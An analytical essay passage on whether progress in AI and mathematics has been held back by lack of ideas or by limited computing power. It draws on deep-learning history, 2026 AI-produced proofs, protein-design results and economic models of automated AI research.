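In early 2011 a Swiss group ran convolutional networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips built for video games. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three standard image sets. That August the group won a traffic-sign contest with an error rate of 0.56%, and according to its leader, Jürgen Schmidhuber, its method was the only one that beat humans. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a larger network, now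 known as AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses missed the correct answer for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet and the 1989 digit reader are the same kind of network, but at very different sizes. The operation counts are rough estimates.

| | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,760 | 60 million | 6,000 |
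| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 160 |
| Numbers describing each image | 256 | About 150,000 | 590 |
| Operations in training | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 8 million |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | 2 |

The fastest supercomputer of 1990 could do about four billion operations a second. It would have taken about four years to train AlexNet, and the workstation that LeCun's group used would have taken about 60,000 years. The photographs would also have been hard to get. The dataset's makers collected them from the web and paid people through an online marketplace to label them. Neither the web nor such marketplaces existed in 1990. A government could perhaps have paid for scanners, labellers and four years of supercomputer time, but it would have had little reason to expect a result.

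The research group Epoch AI estimates that training the Swiss group's network required 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would have taken the 1990 supercomputer about 75 days. But Cireşan and colleagues made 250 training runs just to compare four set-ups on one of their image sets. At up to 75 days each, those runs could have taken 50 years. So even where the computers of the time could handle a single experiment, they were too slow for the number of experiments researchers needed.

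New machines seem to have mattered more than new ideas in 2011. Cireşan and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, and a type of unit from LeCun's work of 1998. The biggest design difference was that their network kept only the strongest response in each small region of the image, a technique from the early 1990s. AlexNet did include newer techniques, and Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without one of them, a faster-learning unit. They attribute the disappointments of the 1980s to deep networks' need for far more labelled data and "hugely more computation".

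Some of the delay was still due to a lack of recognition. Around the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Such attitudes may have kept people from trying large networks on GPUs a few years sooner, but they can hardly explain the two-decade delay after 1989.

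### What a 1989 workstation could have tested

The best evidence for a shortage of insight would be an idea that came late even though older computers could have tested it. Karpathy's reconstruction of a 1989 neural network comes close to a direct test of whether there were such ideas. He kept the network the same size, added techniques from the next 33 years, and counted its mistakes on 2,007 test digits. The original images are lost, so he used similar ones from a later collection.

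| Version of the network | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt as in 1989 | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 87 |
| Plus a modern optimiser | 72 |
| Plus training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Plus dropout and newer units | 32 |
| 1989 version with about seven times as many images | 54 |
| All the newer techniques and the extra images | 24 |

An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Together, the newer techniques removed about 60% of the mistakes. In 1989 they would have lengthened training from 3 days to almost 12, which a patient researcher could have accepted. Shifting an image by one pixel needs no theory and almost no computing power. Dropout is only slightly harder to program, but it did not appear until 2012.

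So useful ideas were available in 1989, and researchers might have found some of them by thinking more. But Karpathy already knew which techniques would work, while a researcher in 1989 would have had to try many that did not. At 12 days a run, one workstation could test about 30 in a year. Karpathy's laptop ran the original training in 90 seconds, so it could finish 30 of the 12-day runs in about three hours. Faster computers helped people find ideas that needed little computation as well as use ideas that needed a lot, and the history of dropout alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

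Three other cheap ideas are famous for coming late, and each turns out to be a weaker example than it looks.

The first is the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The output of older units levels off for large positive and negative inputs, which slows learning. In a test by Krizhevsky and colleagues, a four-layer network learned six times as fast with rectified linear units as with older ones. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the same function in 1969, but it became popular only after 2010. When Karpathy changed only the units in the 1989 network, he saw no substantial gain, so someone who tried the idea on the problems of the day could reasonably have dropped it.

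Initialisation is the choice of starting values for a network's parameters. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule that keeps signals from fading or exploding as they pass through many layers. The arithmetic is simple enough that someone could have worked it out in the 1980s. But the 1989 paper already scaled its starting values to the number of inputs each unit had, as far as Karpathy can tell from a garbled formula. Cireşan and colleagues set their records with one fixed range of starting values for every layer, so Glorot and Bengio's better rule was not essential at that depth.

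Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, which lets researchers train networks with a hundred layers or more. They became standard after 2015, but a researcher could have shown that they work in 1989. A network with 30 layers of 20 units needs only about a quarter as much arithmetic per image as the 1989 digit reader, and the researcher could have compared versions with and without the connections in a few days. That comparison could not have shown that such depth was useful. Karpathy says that skip connections become relevant only in much larger models, and a shallow network would probably have read the digits just as well.

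That leaves dropout and shifted images as the clearest cases of missing insight, and together they perhaps halved the errors. Karpathy concludes that he would have needed a bigger computer to improve the network much further.

### Hardware and benchmarks as judges

Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Good ideas that suit them badly look like failures, and it can take a long time for their value to be recognised. She expects specialised AI chips to make it even harder to pursue ideas outside the mainstream. Convolutional networks fit her argument because the chips that made them practical had been designed for an unrelated purpose. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current systems. Chips now favour the transformer, the design behind most language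 models, and this may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as diffusion models for text.

The transformer probably benefited from its hardware. It processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, while an LSTM must take the words in order. But hardware cannot be the whole explanation, because transformers still have a large advantage over LSTMs when researchers count arithmetic operations, regardless of how fast a chip performs them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can also direct the design of hardware, and recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available. In this way, more thinking could shorten the wait for suitable hardware.

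A similar argument concerns benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare methods. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that choosing different tasks can change which method appears best. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks determine which ideas researchers pursue for long enough to prove useful. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, simpler methods called support vector machines did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers shifted their attention to them. A new method also has to compete with methods that other people have spent years tuning.

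Support vector machines were often the better tool on small datasets, so choosing them is hard to call a mistake. But benchmarks on those datasets did not show how much neural networks would improve with more data. The dispute ended in 2012, when error rates on a new benchmark of over a million photographs convinced the sceptics without further argument. An AI system that judged ideas by today's benchmarks would likewise miss how much a method could improve with more data, but one that only reasoned about the ideas might not have convinced anyone.

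### Gains that grow with size

Skip connections and mixtures of experts helped only in large networks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to estimate how much of AI's progress came from such methods. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. A new method that matches the old one with a tenth of the computing power has a gain of ten.

The gain need not be a fixed number. Suppose that with computing power $C$, the old method's avoidable error is $A\,C^{-a}$ and the new method's is $B\,C^{-b}$. The gain is then

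$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If $b$ is 0.10 and $a$ is 0.07, the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. With those values, a method that made no difference at 10¹⁶ operations would have a gain of 63 at 10²² operations.

An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods gave a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of that gain by removing improvements from small language models one at a time. Most contributed less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but because the improvements overlap, together they gave only 7.9-fold.

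Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended this trend to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate for a typical notable model of 2023, and got a 352-fold gain. They add a 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that they can account for.

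The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a model trained with 10²² operations would normally have, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large one. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs. The main finding is more secure than the figure because the transformer's advantage was already growing within the range of the experiments.

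Two other measurements suggest that progress is slower in small models. In an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, against about 3 times in the study by Ho and colleagues. The other measurement comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, described by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two analysts used the contest to estimate progress since 2019, and both got 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. Gains that appear only at large scale could explain the gap, but these studies also leave out some kinds of improvement.

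Patel and Han attribute a gain of 12.0 to better data and 3.7 to better models. They think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing the failures that come with size. Their results may overstate the value of carefully chosen data, because they used small models, and large models have enough capacity to learn from worse text too. If better data is as important as they found, automated research has an advantage, because an AI system can compare many ways of filtering text in experiments that need little compute.

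### Ideas that small experiments did find

Sanderson and colleagues tried to separate the advances that help small models from those that help only large ones. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one technique at a time. A gain below one means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
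| Layer normalisation (steadies the signals in each layer) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word positions) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to run the calculation | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer pairs of words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first two techniques as useful at any size and the last two as dependent on scale. Their results support this only loosely. The combined gain from the first two fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, and neither of the last two reached a gain of one. Yet in the larger model, both of the last two finished with slightly lower error than the unmodified version, which is hard to reconcile with gains below one. Results from two sizes so close together are also weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

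Other work suggests that small experiments contribute more. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations in two leading language models and estimated how much computing power their inventors had used. Half would have been possible with only the computing power used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or with only eight modern chips. For the innovations that needed a lot of computing power, the requirement doubled every year.

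In the contest that METR describes, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of earlier work for 3.0 and new inventions for 1.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from noticing and applying published work, and more readers could speed that up. AI agents are credited in four of the records, all for fairly minor changes. One agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, a fault that the human contributors had missed for months.

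Developers of much larger models later adopted Muon, an optimiser that came out of a small experiment, though it may be less useful at scale than it first appeared. Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers and found that the speed advantage of the fastest group, which includes Muon, shrank from 1.4 times in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The ranking of optimisers can also depend on training length. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the optimiser SOAP beat the standard one in runs of ordinary length but fell behind in longer ones.

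### Why thinking cannot settle the question

Small tests can therefore mislead, because some gains shrink with size and others appear only at larger sizes. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an idea at several small sizes and extending the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but the trend may change at larger sizes. The better balance between model size and amount of text, worth a factor of 3.7, corrected a rule that other researchers had drawn from experiments in 2020. Later work attributed the error partly to the small size of the models in those experiments.

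More thinking can suggest which ideas ought to improve with scale and design better tests of them, but somebody has to train a large model to confirm that an idea does improve. Suppose a laboratory can use 10²⁴ operations a year for experiments. That is enough for a million tests of 10¹⁸ operations or 100 tests of 10²². If AI researchers supplied a thousand promising ideas, the laboratory could test all of them at the smaller size with a thousandth of its annual compute. It could test at most 100 at the larger size, even if the researchers supplied ten times as many ideas.

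The choice of which 100 to test would then matter a great deal, and the small tests might give the wrong result for the most important ideas. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, sparse attention needed about twice as much computing power as ordinary attention. A researcher with no larger model to try it on would have had good reason to abandon it.

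## Old mathematical problems solved by AI in 2025 and 2026

Mathematicians, unlike AI researchers, can find out whether an idea works without running an experiment. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This makes mathematics the cleanest test of what extra thinking can do. If AI systems solve an old problem soon after they start work on it, with no new measurements or materials, the problem had probably stayed unsolved because people hadn't thought about it enough.

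Many old problems can't be solved until other mathematics has been developed. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof relied on theories from the 20th century. But those theories also came from thinking, unlike the viral DNA sequences that CRISPR researchers lacked in 1990. Some proofs do need more than thinking, such as the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

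### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem starts with a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Solving it means finding out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. With $n$ switches there are $2^n$ settings, so each extra switch doubles the number to check.

In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a better method, which takes about $1.334^n$ steps, and by 2019 other researchers had got this down to about $1.307^n$. For 100 switches, that reduced the number of steps from about 3 trillion to 400 billion. The number still grew exponentially, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that it always would. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some constant $c$ greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. A stronger version,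 SETH, is that as the conditions grow beyond three switches, no algorithm can do much better than trying every setting.

Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) or a stronger hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Researchers used the assumption to show that other problems are hard. For example, if ETH were true, nobody could find a group of $k$ mutual friends in a large network much faster than by trying every group of that size.

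To refute ETH, one has to find an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI's paper contains such an algorithm, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For $n$ switches and $m$ conditions, its running time is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

where $O$ hides constant factors. Dividing the exponent by $n$ leaves $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Whatever constant $c$ somebody proposes, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps. It also works for longer conditions, so SETH is false too.

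The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. The values below use logarithms to base 2 and set the hidden constant to one.

| Number of switches | Exponent divided by $n$ |
|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ (65,536) | 1.00 |
| $2^{64}$ | 0.75 |
| $2^{256}$ | 0.50 |
| $2^{1,024}$ | 0.31 |
| $2^{65,536}$ | 0.06 |

The older $1.307^n$ method has a value of 0.39 at every size. On these figures, the new algorithm would be faster only somewhere above $2^{256}$ switches, far more than any computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the algorithm tries every combination when there are fewer than $2^{131,071}$ switches and conditions. The discovery therefore changes what computer scientists know about the limits of computation but does not change practical software. It also does not help with some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour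 through a list of cities.

An internal Claude model at Anthropic found its algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. OpenAI's model found one on the same day. Both companies published on 26 October, with Lean proofs and the same formula for the running time. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but one still fast enough to refute ETH.

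Fourteen million tokens is roughly ten million words, which would take a person writing 1,000 words a day almost 30 years. That is a lot of thinking for one person but not for a research field. The dates probably coincide more because of when the models became good enough, or when the companies gave them the problem, than because of any recent development in complexity theory. The matching formulas also suggest that the two models reasoned similarly, in which case the second model added little to the chance of success.

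### Did the refutation need new tools?

If the refutation used only methods known for decades, almost all of the delay was spent waiting for someone to have the idea. The later proofs suggest that it needed no recent methods. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler but somewhat slower version. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted one in 18 pages. According to Cook (2026), they describe it as "elementary and self-contained" in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, so a reader can follow it without knowing any advanced theory.

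An elementary proof can still contain a new trick. Mazor and Pass write that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, although they used OpenAI's Astra model extensively to explore the problem. They also knew that a proof existed, which gave them a large advantage over anyone searching in 1999. Even so, the 18-page argument required no laboratory results or computing power that researchers lacked in 1999.

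Researchers may not have looked very hard for a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). They kept lowering the base of the exponential running time, from 1.334 to 1.307, while hundreds of papers treated ETH as a reasonable assumption. A graduate student who believed it had little reason to spend years trying to disprove it. So the refutation may resemble the overlooked ideas that had a low chance of being discovered in any given year, even though ETH itself was famous.

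Number theorists tried for decades to prove that Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist, so lack of effort cannot explain the delay. OpenAI's models proved it in October 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Ben Green of Oxford then obtained a much neater proof through conversations with Astra, and how others simplified it further. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened it to three pages while trying to use "more elementary classical machinery".

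Andrew Granville, one of the number theorists who had spent decades on the problem, called seeing the proof "quite emotional". Many able people had looked for the proof, and it turned out to be short, at least for a reader who already knows the classical theorems. Their combined chance of finding it in any given year must have been low. A few more number theorists with the same training might have raised that chance only slightly, so the AI may have helped by searching differently as well as by searching more.

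Other AI proofs required more invention. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems for which even finding an approximate answer is hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, read the one OpenAI's model produced. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she described a "completely new bizarre code" built by a strange recursive construction. This problem, too, needed more thought, but probably several new ideas and not just one new combination of old ones.

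### Local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis

The 1991 local smoothing conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October 2026 and formalized the proof in Lean the next day. OpenAI announced the result together with the refutation of ETH in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction, in any number of dimensions. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Human mathematicians were therefore making progress, and some of the 35 years may have gone into intermediate results that any proof would have needed.

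In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which the function equals zero. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from some trivial exceptions, every zero is a complex number with a real part of exactly one half. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026. In a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), he wrote that he had found it "working with Claude", so the result is evidence about an expert using AI, not about AI alone.

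Alpöge published only a Lean proof of 17 million lines, without an ordinary paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day. They had "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The proof is so long that it is hard to tell which ideas it needs and how old they are. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem AI has solved, but for now its proof offers less evidence about why the solution took so long than the three-page proof about Landau-Siegel zeros does.

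### Nine out of ten problems remained open

Solved problems make news, but most failed attempts leave no record. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published its largest batch of results, 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One internal model produced all of them. This batch is unusually informative because outsiders know roughly how many problems the model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number at about 4,000.

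The success rate was therefore about 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model completely solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute-force search.

If human mathematicians would have solved 1% of the 4,000 problems each year, they would have needed almost ten years to solve the 372 that OpenAI published in one evening. But the model did not solve another 372 the next day. It had solved the problems within its reach, and the remaining 90% may require better models, more computing power or different ideas. A sudden burst of solutions is weaker evidence about the lasting pace of discovery than the same number spread over several years.

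Computing power may account for some of the successes. OpenAI had used swarms of 10,000 agents for an earlier result. But for the October batch, Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. A university could have paid that much, so the cost of computing cannot explain why these problems went unsolved for so long. However, no model this good was available earlier.

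The most important open problem in computer science, whether P equals NP, remains unsolved. P equals NP if every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the October results brought an answer closer. After the Riemann hypothesis was settled, he advised readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect an answer from AI soon. He thinks it needs new techniques that AI will not devise on its own. He is well placed to judge, but he has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought a system able to fill in and check the details of his own proofs was a long way off. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to foresee AI finding the proofs itself.

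### Answers that were already in print

Some problems listed as open had already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of these problems, objected. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025) that Bloom marks a problem as open when he personally does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

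The announcement was mistaken as proof of mathematical talent, but it is good evidence of delayed recognition. The answer to one of the ten problems had been in a German paper since around 1960. Bloom and the visitors to his site had overlooked it, even though they were looking for such papers. Old papers often contain solutions given in passing, in another language or in different terms, so a search for the problem's usual wording misses them.

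The Gemini study by Feng and colleagues, which turned up the 1981 remark about problem 1089, found the same pattern. Eight of the 13 catalogue problems it settled already had answers in the literature. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Human experts had to grade about 200 candidate answers to find those 13, since most were wrong and many of the rest solved a misread version of the problem.

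AI systems have also found new answers to Erdős's questions. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured a limit. OpenAI tested a general-purpose model on a collection of his problems, and the model disproved the conjecture. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Many people had worked on that question. Few had since thought about most of the problems with forgotten answers, so forgetting those answers did little harm.

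The information scientist Don Swanson had described a more valuable kind of overlooked answer in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). One group of papers may show that A affects B, and another that B affects C, but nobody has read both and concluded that A may affect C. His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up. Medical papers reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and their platelets clumped together. Papers on diet reported that fish oil thins the blood and reduces clumping. The two sets of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson, who was not a doctor, proposed from reading alone that fish oil might help.

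In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a small controlled trial of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome. The oil delayed attacks in patients who had the syndrome on its own, but not in those whose syndrome came from another disease. Swanson had therefore found a good hypothesis by reading, but not a treatment, and only testing in patients could show where the hypothesis failed.

The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of topics. A thousand topics form about 500,000 pairs, and many of these share a middle term as vague as "inflammation". An AI system could list them all in a day, but doctors would still need a way to choose the few that deserve a trial.

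### Proteins still have to be tested

OpenAI's work on proteins shows the difference between the two kinds of problem. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and pick candidates. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

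That is a high rate for a task in which almost any random sequence would fail. But nobody knew which 11% would work until a laboratory had made and tested the designs. If every design has an independent 11% chance of working, a team has to test about nine to expect one success, and 26 to be 95% sure of at least one. Ten times as many designs of the same quality would need ten times as many tests.

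Better thinking could raise the success rate. At 50%, testing five designs would give a 97% chance of at least one success, with about a fifth of the laboratory work. Some testing would always remain, and a design that binds must still work safely in animals and people before it can become a medicine. By contrast, a mathematician with 26 candidate proofs can have a computer reject the 25 bad ones within hours, and the one that passes needs no further testing.

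Even in mathematics, this advantage applies only to questions that someone has already stated precisely. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that a new definition will be fruitful or that a conjecture is worth pursuing.

### Is human attention the new limit?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. This used to be a good proxy because a person could rarely solve a hard problem without understanding something new about it, but an AI system can now produce a correct proof that no person understands.

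In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow gives an example of the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. As a graduate student in 1985, he checked every step of a difficult handwritten proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it instead, which he could not give. He understood the result properly only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. Proof-checking software can likewise verify every step of a proof without providing the intuition behind it.

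The AI proofs widened this gap. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that almost no human yet understood any of the new proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. OpenAI calls its later manuscripts "raw research data". Its model found the ETH algorithm in a day, but the first version was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are now leading the effort to study the proof, and a conference on it may follow in 2027. The Riemann proof is the extreme case, since reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

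There are also signs that attention can keep up with new results. Simpler refutations of ETH appeared within two days, and the proof about Landau-Siegel zeros shrank to three pages within a month. AI did much of this work too. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the shorter proofs, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main idea, tries to fill in the details himself and asks more questions when he gets stuck.

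These papers are unusually hard to read, and few people can read any one of them. Their number is not an obstacle, because mathematicians publish more than 100,000 papers a year and 722 more would add less than 1%. The quick simplifications all concern famous problems that experts already cared about. Experts may make no such effort for a result on a less popular question. That result could become a sleeping beauty, and its author would have no intuition to pass on to later readers.

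How much this slows discovery depends on whether humans or AI make the next discoveries. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results would do many new things with them, some of practical value. This is partly why he wants to keep human understanding at the centre. He adds that people could also leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI. An AI system can already use a theorem that no human has read, since a Lean proof is as easy to build on as any other. If AI did this work, human attention would limit what people understand and what they choose to do with it outside mathematics more than it would limit the number of new theorems.

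## Forecasts of automated AI research

In automated AI research, AI systems would do most or all of the work of improving AI systems, and the improved systems would then do the next round. New training methods have to be tested on computers, so the speed of progress would depend largely on how much extra thinking can achieve without a matching increase in computing power for experiments.

### The share of research that is thinking

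The simplest forecast divides research time into thinking and everything else. If thinking takes up a fraction $f$ of the time and AI makes it $s$ times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If thinking takes 90% of research time and AI does it ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than ten times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before. For CRISPR, Amodei's own example, thinking took about 24% of the time, so the limit was 1.3 times as fast.

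*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that gives a rough idea of $f$ at an AI company. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If that work used to take 26% of the time and AI now did it instantly, research would run 1.35 times as fast. Automating the last tasks would raise this ceiling the most. Going from 26% to 50% would raise it from 1.35 to 2, while going from 90% to 95% would raise it from 10 to 20.

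The formula's weakness is that it holds the experiments fixed. A researcher with more time to think can choose better experiments and run fewer of them.

### Replacing experiments with thinking

Economists allow for this with a formula in which one input can partly replace another:

$$Y = \left(aK^{p} + (1-a)L^{p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $K$ is computing power for experiments, $L$ is thinking and $a$ is the weight on computing power. The parameter $p$ sets the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-p)$, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. If computing power doesn't grow, extra thinking can raise output only up to a limit when the elasticity is below one, but without limit when it is one or more. The table shows the gain in output when $a$ is 0.5 and computing power stays the same.

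| Elasticity | $p$ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minus infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

With ten times the thinking, the gains for elasticities of 0.5 and above fall between 1.8 and 4.6. Forecasters who disagree about the elasticity could therefore agree fairly closely about the early stages of automation but disagree widely about the later stages.

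The result also depends on $a$, the weight given to thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought report about technology in general, in effect assumes an elasticity of one and a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of American spending on research and development. Ten times the thinking would then produce five times the research effort. AI companies spend a larger share on computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, ten times the thinking would produce 2.2 times the research effort.

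### Two estimates from the same four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers' effort, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If it can easily replace researchers' effort, companies should respond by using far more of it per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

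Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the leading models. When they counted experiments near the size of those models instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two estimates conflict because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, the companies' spending on computing grew relative to their spending on wages. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price falls are probably using it to replace other things, but if they do so as its price rises, they probably can't do without it.

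Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

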